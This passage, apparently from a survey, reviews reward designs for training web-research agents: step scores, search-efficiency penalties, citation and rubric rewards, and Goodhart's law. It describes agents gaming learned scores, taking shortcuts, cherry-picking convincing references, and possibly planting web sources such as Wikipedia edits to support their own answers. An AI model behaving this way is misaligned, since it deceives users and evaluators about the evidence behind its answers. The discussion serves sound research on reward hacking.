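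Wen and colleagues deal with this partly through a second technique. When a query scores 0, a model rewrites it and the agent continues from there, so training can compare two trajectories that are identical up to that query. They tested the two techniques separately and together in the last stage of training, on four sets of multi-hop questions. Standard GRPO reached 34.8%, rewriting alone 35.1%, the new reward alone 35.8%, and both together 37.5%.

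The same scores helped more at an earlier stage, when Wen and colleagues used them to choose examples for the agent to imitate. Keeping only the trajectories in which every query scored 1 raised accuracy from 28.7% to 31.7%, using 60% of the training data. That is three times the gain from adding the scores to the reward. DeepSeek likewise found step scorers more helpful for selecting outputs than for large-scale training.

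The scores also contain errors. In a sample of 100 trajectories, the small scoring model agreed with human annotators on just over 80% of queries. If its mistakes were independent, it would match the annotators on every query in a five-query search only about a third of the time.

The McCarthy example also shows that a query can look better before its results are seen than after. A supervisor who had not seen the results might well have approved "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy", because the wording was sensible and the purpose was clear, but the query scored 0 because of what the search engine returned.

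### Crediting the evidence that each step finds

Luo and colleagues avoid asking whether a search was sensible and ask whether it found a fact from their list. One of their questions asks which academic journal published a writer's research on African literature. It identifies the writer only through clues about a concert tour and a film, and the list contains seven facts, including the year the tour ended, the two continents it visited and the year the film came out. If K facts are on the list, the reward for step t is

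r_t = (facts first supported at step t) / K

A page that gives the tour's final year and both continents scores 3/7, or about 0.43. A later page with the same information scores zero, because a fact counts only the first time it appears.

A search that finds nothing can still lead to one that does, so each step also receives part of the reward for later steps. The share falls by 5% with every step of distance. A fruitless search just before the one that found three facts therefore gets 0.95 × 0.43, or about 0.41. That is fair if the fruitless search ruled out a wrong path, but a pointless search in the same position gets the same credit.

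Luo and colleagues then compare each step with steps that other attempts took when they had found exactly the same facts. If there are too few of these, they use steps taken after finding the same number of facts, and failing that, all the steps on that question. They multiply the resulting step-level advantage by 0.5 and add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage, so the final answer still counts.

Across five benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 32.3%, compared with 27.3% for GRPO, and their 30-billion-parameter agent averaged 34.3%, compared with 30.6%. Nearly half of the smaller agent's total gain came from GAIA, where it improved from 34.8% to 45.9%. GiGPO, a general-purpose method that also gives each step its own advantage but does not use the list of facts, averaged only 24.8% with the smaller agent, so finer credit alone was not enough. Huang and colleagues' gain from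 crediting searches that retrieved needed evidence is consistent with this.

One weakness of a list of facts is that it describes only one route to the answer. An agent could search for the article directly and never look up the tour. It would still earn the full outcome reward, but its steps would score lower than those of an agent that worked through every clue. This may be common, because the typical successful attempt in Luo and colleagues' sample found fewer than half of the listed facts. Some of those agents probably guessed or relied on memory, and others may have found a shorter route.

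Wu and colleagues do without a step scorer altogether. They had a stronger model collect "evidence anchors" for each training question, which are short pieces of evidence from the web, about five per question. When the agent fails, they run its trajectory through a copy of the agent's model whose prompt also contains these anchors and the agent's wrong answer. They then compare how probable each step is with and without the extra information. In the usual case, where the failed attempt has a negative advantage, the weight on a step is

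w = min(P_without / P_with, 1 + ε)

If the anchors make a step in a wrong-answer attempt twice as probable, the step's weight is 0.5 and training penalises it half as much. If they make the step less probable, the penalty grows, up to a limit set by ε. Attempts with the right answer keep their ordinary GRPO advantage. The final answer determines whether training encourages or discourages an attempt, and the anchors change only the size of the penalty.

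Wu and colleagues found that training the agent to copy the better-informed version made it worse. On 50 training questions, adding the anchors raised the model's accuracy from 46% to 82% and cut its average number of turns from 17.7 to 3.5, because it no longer had to find the evidence. Agents trained to copy it also searched less, even though they had no anchors. On a subset of BrowseComp, they took 30.9 turns and got 11.8% right, while agents trained with GRPO took 36.1 turns and got 12.8% right. Weighting the steps instead brought accuracy to 14.5%. Weighting every word fragment separately gave only 11.8%, which suggests that it is better to assign credit to a whole search than to the individual words in it.

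In the main experiment, the average score on three benchmarks was 41.2% before reinforcement learning, 43.6% after GRPO and 46.0% after the new method. The number of turns was nearly the same, at 20.0 for GRPO and 20.5 for the new method. Scoring the steps added about 5% to the cost of training, not counting the work of collecting the anchors.

The weights also look reasonable on inspection. In one search for an employee of the consultancy ERNI, the comparison reduced the penalty on a single query that checked whether a named person worked on medical technology, and increased it on a batch of four queries that recombined words from the question.

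| Method | What raises a step's score | What training requires | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Making a right answer more likely | Repeated attempts at questions with known answers | 29.5% → 38.8% (compared with no scorer) |
| Wen and colleagues | A new query that finds what it was looking for | Known answers and a judge | 34.8% → 35.8% (compared with GRPO, reward alone) |
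| Luo and colleagues | Finding a needed fact for the first time | A list of needed facts and a judge | 27.3% → 32.3% (compared with GRPO, smaller agent) |
| Wu and colleagues | Becoming more probable once the model sees the evidence | Known answers and collected evidence | 43.6% → 46.0% (compared with GRPO) |

These gains come from different models and benchmarks, so we can't use them to rank the methods, but they do support the claim that an outcome reward leaves useful information unused. Every method in the table relies on known answers or known facts during training, so they are hard to extend to the open questions for which Ought most wanted process supervision. Lee and colleagues' scorer is a partial exception because it doesn't need known answers once trained, although they tested it only on questions that had them.

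### Rewarding fewer searches

A good search should also avoid waste. The simplest way to encourage this is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every search. If a right answer is worth 1 and each search subtracts 0.1, another search is worth making only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points. That may be reasonable for an easy question, but on a hard one the agent may need ten searches before any answer is possible, and the penalty would then cancel the whole reward for getting it right. In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) likewise criticise penalties on search depth, which they say can leave an agent with too little information on complex questions.

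They first tested how many searches agents need by making models search a fixed number of times. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, a 14-billion-parameter model came close to its best accuracy after one search. On the multi-hop questions of Bamboogle, it needed three, and further searches made it less accurate. A 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the largest number of searches they tried. The right number therefore depends on the agent as well as the question, and it should change as the agent improves.

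Sun and colleagues' reward estimates this number separately for each attempt. After every search, the agent gives a provisional answer based on what it has found so far. The target, t*, is the first search after which that answer matches the key. Leaving out a tiny constant, each search then earns

- 0.4 / t* − 0.05, if it is one of the first t* searches;
- −0.1, if it comes after them;
- 0.025, if the agent never reaches the right answer.

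The searches up to the target earn a total of 0.4 − 0.05t*, which is 0.35 if the agent needed one search and 0.25 if it needed three. For a question on which the agent needs three searches, the table compares this reward with a flat penalty of 0.1. Both columns include 1 point for a right answer and leave out AutoSearch's smaller rewards for formatting and improving the provisional answer.

| What the agent does | Flat charge | AutoSearch |
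|---|---|---|
| Searches three times and answers correctly | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Searches five times and answers correctly | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Searches once and answers wrongly | −0.10 | 0.025 |
| Searches five times without ever finding the answer | −0.50 | 0.125 |

Both rewards score a correct answer higher if it took three searches rather than five. They differ when the agent fails. With a flat penalty per search, the agent scores higher if it fails quickly, so it learns to give up on questions that it rarely gets right. AutoSearch gives a failing agent a slightly higher score if it keeps searching.

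Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with and without the efficiency term and tested it on six question sets. Adding the term cut the average number of searches per question by almost 60%, from 3.28 to 1.36, while average accuracy rose from 43.3% to 44.3%. Accuracy rose on four of the sets but fell on Natural Questions, from 44.2% to 43.7%, and on Bamboogle, from 33.8% to 33.1%. The agent trained with the term also searched more on harder questions, averaging 1.03 searches on Natural Questions and 1.83 on Bamboogle. With a 7-billion-parameter model, AutoSearch reached 48.0% with 1.27 searches, while Sun and colleagues' reproduction of Search-R1 reached 46.8% with 2.36. They did not train an agent with a flat penalty, so their criticism of flat penalties rests more on reasoning than on a direct comparison.

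### Waste or checking?

AutoSearch counts every search after the first right answer as redundant, but the agent does not have the answer key. Suppose the first page it opens gives 1998 as the year the bridge reopened, and the agent then searches for a newspaper report to confirm the date. A careful researcher would do the same, but if 1998 is correct, the confirming search incurs a 0.1 penalty. Trajectory C, which found nothing and guessed the right year after one search, would get the highest possible efficiency score.

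The reward leaves room for checking, because a check that corrects a mistake gains far more reward than it loses. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 1 point for the exact match and up to 1 more for improving the provisional answer. Checking an answer raises the expected reward if it corrects a mistake more than about one time in twenty. The agent will learn to check to the extent that checking raised its reward during training. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for answers to standard questions, and a second look probably changed little. A second source would be worth more on the live web, where pages repeat one another's mistakes, but the agent would have had no practice in looking for one.

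Defenders of the reward can argue that extra searching often does harm. Sun and colleagues' larger models became less accurate when they searched too many times, and Onweller and colleagues found that factual support for citations fell as agents searched more deeply. An agent that answers correctly after one good page may well serve its user better than one that reads ten and gets confused. But neither result concerns an agent seeking independent confirmation of a particular claim. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy and search counts, so their results don't show how much of the missing searching was waste and how much was checking.

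The other search rewards do little to encourage an agent to confirm what it finds either. Luo and colleagues' step reward gives no credit for a second source on a fact the agent has already found. Wen and colleagues' judge could easily label a confirming query unnecessary.

### When the step score becomes the target

The strongest practical worry about step scores is that agents will pursue them at the expense of the answer. Lee and colleagues saw something like this without training the agent. Their scorer's benefit grew as the agent proposed more candidate steps, reaching 8.9 percentage points with eight candidates on the middle level of GAIA, but accuracy fell with sixteen. The scorer increasingly chose steps that seemed likely to resolve some uncertainty, even when another candidate was already the correct answer. The agent kept exploring until it ran out of steps without answering.

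A similar problem appears in training when the step score counts for too much. When Luo and colleagues varied the weight on their evidence signal, their smaller agent's accuracy on GAIA rose from 34.7% at a weight of 0 to 45.9% at 0.5, then fell to 37.2% at 1. They suggest that too much emphasis on collecting evidence interferes with putting an answer together.

Small rewards can also add up over a long search. AutoSearch's reward of 0.025 for each search in a failed attempt is negligible when the agent searches two or three times. Over the 38 turns of a typical BrowseComp attempt, it would come to 0.95, almost as much as the point for an exact match. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only relatively low limits on the number of searches. Scoring written reasoning rather than actions carries a further risk that the model will learn to write reasoning that scores well without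 changing how it searches.

Designers limit these problems by making the reward depend mainly on the final answer. Wen and colleagues cap the total effect of query scores, Luo and colleagues settled on a weight of 0.5, and Wu and colleagues never let the step comparison override the outcome. These precautions make sense when there is a reliable answer key, but they move the methods further from what Ought proposed. Ought warned that once developers adjust a system's components to improve an overall metric, people can soon lose the ability to interpret those components in isolation. An agent trained this way may write queries that each look sensible, but training selected them largely because they led to answers that matched the key.

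## The case for scoring the evidence behind each claim

Users of a research agent rarely see its searches, but they do see its answer and citations. A reward can directly score how well those citations support the answer's claims. The main argument for scoring support, which also underlies WebGPT's rating instructions, is that support is easier to check than truth. A rater may have to repeat the research to find out whether a bridge reopened in 1998, but only has to read the cited page to see whether it gives that year. A language model can also check the page, with little enough compute to do so for every attempt in a training run, and a user who doubts the answer can repeat the check.

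### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind from DeepMind. DeepMind fine-tuned Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to answer each question with a claim and a quotation from a web page. GopherCite passed the user's question to Google instead of writing its own queries, and read the pages that came back. A constraint on its output forced every quotation to match the page word for word, so it could not invent one. Human raters judged whether the quotation supported the claim.

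The raters compared two answers at a time. They marked whether each was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. A rater who knew that an answer was false had to mark it unsupported. The rater then chose the better answer. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 of these pairs to predict both the choice and whether an answer was plausible and supported. The model's input included the quotation but not the rest of the page, because users would see only the quotation.

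The table shows how often raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported. The short questions came from Google users and the longer ones from "Explain Like I'm Five".

| Method | Short questions | Longer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on approved examples, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
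| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (longer) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

These tests used only about 120 questions of each type, so the margins of error are six to eight points. Still, the best result on short questions is close to the 83.5% success rate that raters gave answers and Wikipedia passages chosen by people. The reward model also helped decide when not to answer. When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions on which its best answer scored lowest, its success rate on the rest rose to about 90% for short questions and 80% for longer ones.

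The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, were much worse. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a supporting quote encourages this mistake. Hardly any pages say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model has little to quote in support of the true answer. They concluded that quoting evidence can be only one part of making a model truthful, because a supported claim can still be false.

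### How common are shortcuts?

Checking answers against a key can identify false answers, but not whether an agent reached a right answer through a shortcut. Supporters of evidence rewards have tried to measure how often agents take such shortcuts.

In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a judge decide whether the reasoning or final answer in agents' trajectories depended on facts in the retrieved text. For Search-R1, neither did in 16.0% of cases, compared with 13.4% for IKEA and 11.1% for AutoRefine, two later agents. The judge was told to ignore whether the answer was right, so these figures are not the share of correct answers that lack evidence.

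Their remedy is to make the agent keep its sources apart. For each query, the agent writes down what it remembers and reads the search results. It then declares which of the two it relied on, and earns a bonus if its answer matches that source. Fabrication fell to about 4%. A 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 41.4% on seven question sets, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1. The reward doesn't require web evidence, since an agent can declare that it used its memory.

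*STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attempts by the evidence they reached. Each training question came with a list of hidden entities to find, such as a person or a city, and of relations between them. Attempts that found none of the listed evidence were right 18.0% of the time, those that found evidence only for entities 30.8%, and those that also verified a relation 69.1%. Accuracy was therefore higher when attempts found more evidence, but success without the listed evidence doesn't prove that the agent took a shortcut. The same is true of the lists of facts that Luo and colleagues used.

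The training questions are part of the problem. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) describes questions whose clues seem to need separate searches, although a single page confirms several of them. An agent that opens this page and answers has skipped steps that the designer intended, but it may still have seen all the evidence.

*Chaining the Evidence*, a January 2026 paper from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, gives the clearest examples of harmful shortcuts. One training question starts with a fundraising body, leads through a hospital, a city built of stone, a bus depot and a highway to a scenic road, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained only on outcomes recognised the road from the last few clues and correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. It considered Ottawa as the city, which was actually Kingston, and moved on without identifying it.

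The same habit led to a wrong answer on a BrowseComp question about the nationality of a journalist who had researched a novel with a spy's help. After 37 rounds without identifying the spy, the agent picked David Ignatius, an American who writes spy novels, and answered "American". The journalist was Australian. The agent cited a page that correctly lists Ignatius as American, so a reward based only on whether the page supported that claim would have missed the error.

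### Checking a chain of facts

A better check would test whether the evidence covers the whole question. *Chaining the Evidence* does this with Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), which scores an attempt in four stages.

1. Before training starts, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the entities that the agent has to find. One fact might be "E1 is a hospital whose name means God's guesthouse" and another "E1 moved into a former religious college in the city E2".
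2. After each attempt, a judge reads the final response and looks for the name of each hidden entity. A fact stays in the running only if the response names every entity in it. The judge doesn't compare these names with the ones the question's designers had in mind.
3. The judge reads what the agent saw of the pages it cited, and decides whether this text fully supports each remaining fact.
4. A program keeps only the supported facts that connect to the final answer. It starts with the facts that mention the answer, adds those that share an entity with them, and continues until it can add no more.

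The rubric reward R_r is the number of facts left at the end divided by the number at the start. The third stage reads at most 20 cited pages, because otherwise an agent could raise its score by citing pages in bulk. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses the same problem by subtracting a penalty for irrelevant citations.

The training method, C-GRPO, combines the rubric reward with the outcome reward R_o:

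R = (1 − α) · R_o + α · R_o · R̂_r

Here R̂_r is the attempt's rubric reward divided by the highest in its GRPO group, and α is the weight on evidence, set at 0.3. Suppose a question has 10 facts, an attempt connects 5 of them to a correct answer, and the best attempt in the group connects 8. Then R̂_r = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and the reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.625 = 0.8875. The reward for a wrong answer is 0, however good its citations are.

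The next table shows that attempt in a group of four and compares its advantage with the advantage it would get from an outcome reward.

| Attempt | Connected facts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with an outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the best evidence | 8 | 1.0 | +0.91 | +0.58 |
| Right, with some evidence | 5 | 0.8875 | +0.62 | +0.58 |
| Right, by guessing | 0 | 0.7 | +0.14 | +0.58 |
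| Wrong | 3 | 0 | −1.66 | −1.73 |

Training still reinforces the lucky guess, but much less than before. If the wrong attempt were not in the group, the guess would get an advantage of −1.31 and training would discourage it. The agent would learn nothing from an outcome reward in that case, because all three remaining answers were right.

The bonus has no effect when only one attempt in the group is right. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a single right answer among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.7 or 1. This happens most often on hard questions, where a right answer is most likely to be luck.

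### What the evidence reward changed

The researchers trained agents with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 synthetic questions. During training, each attempt could use up to 64,000 tokens (fragments of words) of context, covering the agent's reasoning and everything it read. They tested the agents with that limit and with a limit of 128,000 tokens. The table gives the larger agent's accuracy at the higher limit.

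| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 20.5% | 18.9% | 24.8% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (in Chinese) | 24.7% | 26.1% | 33.3% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 54.3% | 52.0% | 57.7% |
| GAIA | 50.8% | 51.1% | 56.3% |

At the longer limit, training on outcomes alone left the agent worse on BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch than before training. It helped at the shorter limit, raising BrowseComp accuracy from 12.2% to 16.0%, but made the agent less able to make use of the longer limit. C-GRPO's average lead over outcome-only training grew from 2.6 points at the shorter limit to 6.0 at the longer one, and from 5.1 to 8.0 points for the smaller agent.

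A difference in the number of tool calls may explain this. Under both rewards, the agents made fewer calls at first, because an attempt that ran out of context received no reward. The number then rose slightly and fell again under the outcome reward, but kept rising under C-GRPO, apparently because the agent was looking for pages to support more of the facts. C-GRPO's outcome reward ended training slightly higher, so the extra searching did not lead to fewer right answers.

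The researchers also counted pages and facts for a set of BrowseComp questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents had solved. These questions averaged 10.1 facts each.

| Agent | Pages cited | Facts supported | Facts connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| C-GRPO | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

C-GRPO trained the agent on almost exactly this measure, so the improvement is unsurprising, and even the best agent connected only about half of the facts. The gains in accuracy are more persuasive because accuracy is measured against an answer key, independently of citations. The agents also improved on DeepResearch Bench, where a judge grades long reports without an answer key. The larger agent scored 42.0 out of 100 there after C-GRPO and 39.3 after outcome-only training.

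### Which parts of the reward matter

The researchers removed or changed parts of the reward and retrained the smaller agent. These are its average scores on the four benchmarks with 128,000 tokens.

| Version of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full C-GRPO (α = 0.3) | 36.6% |
| Without checking that the response names hidden entities | 34.3% |
| More weight on evidence (α = 0.5) | 32.4% |
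| Without checking that facts connect to the answer | 31.9% |
| Less weight on evidence (α = 0.1) | 30.8% |
| Outcome reward only (α = 0) | 28.7% |
| Evidence bonus for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Without the connection check, the agent learned to collect entities that fitted individual facts but were unrelated to its answer. In the example above, it could have named any hospital whose name means God's guesthouse, cited a page about it, and earned credit for the fact. This easy way to earn reward explains why the check is worth nearly five points.

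In the bottom row, the agent did worse than it did with no evidence reward. In a group with few right answers, a well-cited wrong answer scores above the group's average, so training makes such answers more likely. These groups are common early in training, when the agent is weak and many attempts run out of context.

A failed attempt can still contain steps worth rewarding. Huang and colleagues' step-level method, described earlier, credited useful searches even when the final answer was wrong, and accuracy rose. The difference is probably that a bonus for the whole attempt also reinforces the wrong conclusion, while credit for one search need not.

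### A less favourable test

In *STAMP*'s comparisons, C-GRPO did no better than the outcome reward. Starting from the same 30-billion-parameter base model but with different training questions, C-GRPO scored 18.3% on BrowseComp and 23.6% overall. Outcome-only GRPO scored 18.9% and 24.1%.

One possible reason is that outcome-only training worked much better in this experiment. It raised BrowseComp accuracy from 11.1% to 18.9%, whereas in *Chaining the Evidence* it lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 18.9%. An evidence bonus may help mainly when the agent is learning bad habits from the outcome reward. *STAMP* was also testing a rival method, so there was less reason to get the most out of C-GRPO. Either way, the gains in the original paper may not carry over to other training questions.

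Their own method uses citations to decide which searches to credit. A judge checks which cited pages support the entities and relations listed for the question, and the method traces each supporting page back to the step where it first appeared. That step receives a small credit c, capped at 0.10. The method multiplies the step's advantage by 1 + c in a successful attempt and by 1 − c in a failed one, so useful searches in a failed attempt are still discouraged, but less than its other steps. Only about a tenth of steps receive any credit.

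Adding this to the outcome reward raised BrowseComp accuracy from 18.9% to 20.9% and the overall score from 24.1% to 26.7%. Adding it to C-GRPO raised the overall score from 23.6% to 26.0%. Citations therefore carried useful information even in the experiment where a bonus for them did not help. A program that only looked for the right names and keywords on the cited pages could accept a page that mentioned two people without describing how they were related. With that check, BrowseComp accuracy fell to 15.6%, worse than with no credit for citations.

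### Criteria for open questions

All of these methods need questions that designers built from known parts. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, tried to do without them. Their agent, DR Tulu, has 8 billion parameters and writes long reports on questions that people have really asked, mostly about science. Its main reward is a rubric reward with a separate list of criteria for each question. The judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

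S = Σ (weight × judge's mark) / Σ (positive weights)

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a report loses reward for having them.

It is hard to know which criteria to put on the list. A model that writes them from memory tends to write vague ones, such as "the response should discuss benchmarks", which a report can meet by mentioning benchmarks in passing. Shao and colleagues first search the web for each question, then have a model write criteria from what the search finds. Of these, 56% named something specific that a report should contain, compared with 22% of those written from memory.

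The list then changes during training. At each step, the agent writes several reports on the same question. A model compares the reports, along with the sources the agent found, and adds criteria for strengths and faults that the list doesn't yet cover. If every report gets the same mark on a new criterion, the program discards that criterion because it can't be used to separate good reports from bad. Of the remaining new criteria, the program keeps those on which the marks vary most. The criteria from the initial search stay throughout.

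In one small experiment, an agent asked for a survey of a research field sometimes answered in Python code. A new criterion penalising this was soon added, and the code became less common. New criteria can also penalise agents for gaming the citation reward, for example by copying search results word for word or by adding irrelevant but well-cited sentences to the end of a report.

That citation reward is a smaller part of the total. A judge splits the report into claims and gives each one two marks:

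- **Recall** is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A claim with no citation gets 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't.
- **Precision** is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. A claim with no citation gets 1.

Each claim's F1 score combines the two marks, using the same formula as for word overlap. The citation reward is 0.6 times the average F1 plus 0.4 times the share of citations that point to a source the agent retrieved. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) later used the same weights.

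Suppose a report makes four claims. Its sources fully support the first, partly support the second, and are relevant to the third without supporting it. The fourth needs a citation and has none. The F1 scores are 1, 0.67, 0 and 0, which average 0.42. If all the citations point to real sources, the reward is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 = 0.65. That is generous for a report with only one fully supported claim, because 0.4 of it is for not inventing sources. This part of the reward is useful early in training, but it can't distinguish agents that have already learned to cite real pages from one another.

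Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks for long reports from 53.9 to 63.7. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9, but on the scientific benchmark it cost about $1.80 a question, compared with about a fifth of a cent for DR Tulu. On that benchmark, reinforcement learning also raised the share of DR Tulu's cited statements that their sources supported from 65.3% to 88.6%, and the share of statements needing a citation that had a valid one from 51.6% to 73.7%. A fixed pipeline can also produce good citations. Ai2 ScholarQA, which summarises scientific papers using Claude Sonnet, scored 92.4% and 81.2% on these two measures.

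Searching before writing the criteria seems to matter more than changing them later. In tests that started from an earlier version of the agent, with an average score of 55.0, 500 steps of training had these effects:

- A single general instruction to judge quality lowered the average to 53.9.
- Criteria written from memory raised it to 55.2.
- Criteria based on a web search raised it to 56.7.

In a separate 650-step comparison, adding criteria during training brought the average to 58.2, compared with 57.3 for a fixed list based on search. The gap might widen with longer training, since the full run lasted 1,900 steps. These tests varied the criteria but not the citation reward, so they don't show how much of the improvement in citations came from that reward. The researchers switched the citation reward off after 650 steps of the full run because it had stopped rising and the judge's calls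 were slowing training.

Later designs give citations a similar supporting role. *Dr.Credit* (2026) assigns 70% of its reward to written criteria, 15% to citations, and 5% each to formatting, the number of searches and the length of the report. Its citation score depends on whether a claim's sources support it together and on what fraction of them support it individually, so adding a useless source to a well-supported claim lowers the score.

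### Bad sources and missing ones

The CaRR paper acknowledges that its method may not transfer directly to open questions, whose requirements are often unstated. DR Tulu's criteria fill this gap, but a language model writes them, and they are only as complete as the material it has read.

Neither approach measures source quality. In *Chaining the Evidence*, the agent trained with C-GRPO correctly answers the question about the spy and the journalist, and the paper presents its response as "fully solved". Several of the agent's claims about the spy's husband rest on a fan-edited wiki, and another rests on a personal blog. According to one clue, the husband accidentally revealed himself to a group of foreign officers. The agent's source describes an old acquaintance recognising him instead. The agent noticed this mismatch but still cited the source for that clue. A reward for covering every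 clue encourages an agent to accept an approximate match.

A list of approved sources would not solve this. Menick and colleagues point out that even Wikipedia contains errors and biases, and that no list could cover every subject people ask about.

Contrary evidence is a harder problem, because the agent chooses what the judge will read. *SearchAtlas* (2026) examined 100 searches in which a score for well-organised evidence disagreed with the answer key. In one, the agent decided without evidence that a question was about the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It then retrieved facts that contradicted the question's clues but kept collecting material about its chosen answer, and the search scored well because it was orderly.

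Such an agent earns nothing for a wrong answer when there is an answer key, but an open question has no key, so a wrong answer could still be rewarded. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study without mentioning that several others had failed to replicate it, and suggest training a second agent to look for quotations against the claim. None of the rewards described here uses a second agent in this way. If one newspaper reports that the bridge reopened in 1998 and another reports 1999, an agent can satisfy CaRR's support check by citing only the first. If it cites both, the judge might decide that the evidence no longer fully supports 1998, and the more honest answer would earn less.

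## The case that any learned score will be gamed

Sceptics expect failures like this from every learned reward, however carefully its designers build it. A reward model or judge agrees with research quality fairly well on the kinds of output its makers tested. Training then favours outputs that score higher than those, either because they are better or because the score overrates them. As the agent improves, real improvements get harder to find while the score's mistakes remain available, so further training exploits more of those mistakes. Designers can fix the ones they notice, but an agent makes far more attempts than anyone can read.

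### Goodhart's law

The claim that any learned score will be gamed is a version of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). People now usually put it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

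In web research, the law covers two different failures. In one, the score rewards something that only correlates with quality. Suppose careful attempts tend to cite more pages, so the answers that raters prefer tend to have more citations. A reward model can then learn to count citations, which predicts the raters' preferences among the answers they compared. An agent trained on that score will add citations without taking the care that made those answers good.

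In other cases the agent changes the evidence, or the world that the evidence comes from. It might show the judge only the newspaper that says the bridge reopened in 1998, or publish a page that says so and then cite it. A judge that never made a mistake about citation support would still give both answers full marks. More comparisons from raters might stop a reward model from favouring answers with more citations, but they wouldn't help here, because the problem is the evidence the judge is shown.

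*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of these problems, in which counting citations is causal Goodhart and manipulating the evidence is adversarial Goodhart. It also includes regressional Goodhart, where the score is simply an imperfect measure, and extremal Goodhart, where optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. For example, if a reward model is trained on answers with two to six citations, its training data contains no evidence about answers with forty.

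Regressional Goodhart is milder than it sounds. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an output whose score is s points above average:

expected gain in quality = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If answer quality and scoring error have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than the average answer. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring answers still tend to be better.

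That reassurance depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if they are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the highest-scoring outputs. This is because an exceptional score is then more likely to come from a very large error than from an exceptional answer.

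### Convincing references and invented sources

Nakano and colleagues warned in WebGPT that, because the model chose its own references, the reward encouraged it to cherry-pick those it would "expect labelers to find convincing", even if they did not reflect a fair assessment of the evidence. Suppose nine studies find that a supplement does nothing and one finds a benefit. If an answer quotes only the study that found a benefit, the rater would have to search for the other nine to notice the problem.

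They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's habit of accepting the assumptions built into a question. In a small test, they took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and asked about each in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. One affirming question was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though the sample was too small to be sure. The wording had no clear effect on whether the answer endorsed the false belief, and all the models refuted these beliefs more often than they endorsed them. The test also had no comparison with a model never optimised for raters' approval, so it doesn't show whether the reward caused the problem.

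Nakano and colleagues also warned about agents that can act on the web. If WebGPT had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Even if human demonstrators never did this, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce it if the model happened to try it. They thought the actual risk was very low because WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. They argued that more capable models should face a higher burden of proof before getting access to the web, even during training.

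Some agents can now edit web pages, which WebGPT could not. In March 2026 an agent with the username TomWikiAssist researched and wrote new Wikipedia articles until the site blocked it, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent defended its edits by saying they "cited verifiable sources". Neither report suggests that the agent was inventing support for an answer or that a research reward drove it, but an agent with the same access could try to plant a source.

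Some shopping sites automatically turn search queries into permanent pages, so even searching can leave traces on the web. The LessWrong post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* describes Anthropic's finding that agents working on BrowseComp had left such pages behind. One agent correctly inferred that others had searched for the same puzzle before it. The pages may not contain any answers, but they can preserve an earlier agent's guesses, which a careless agent might mistake for independent evidence.

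### Debate as a remedy

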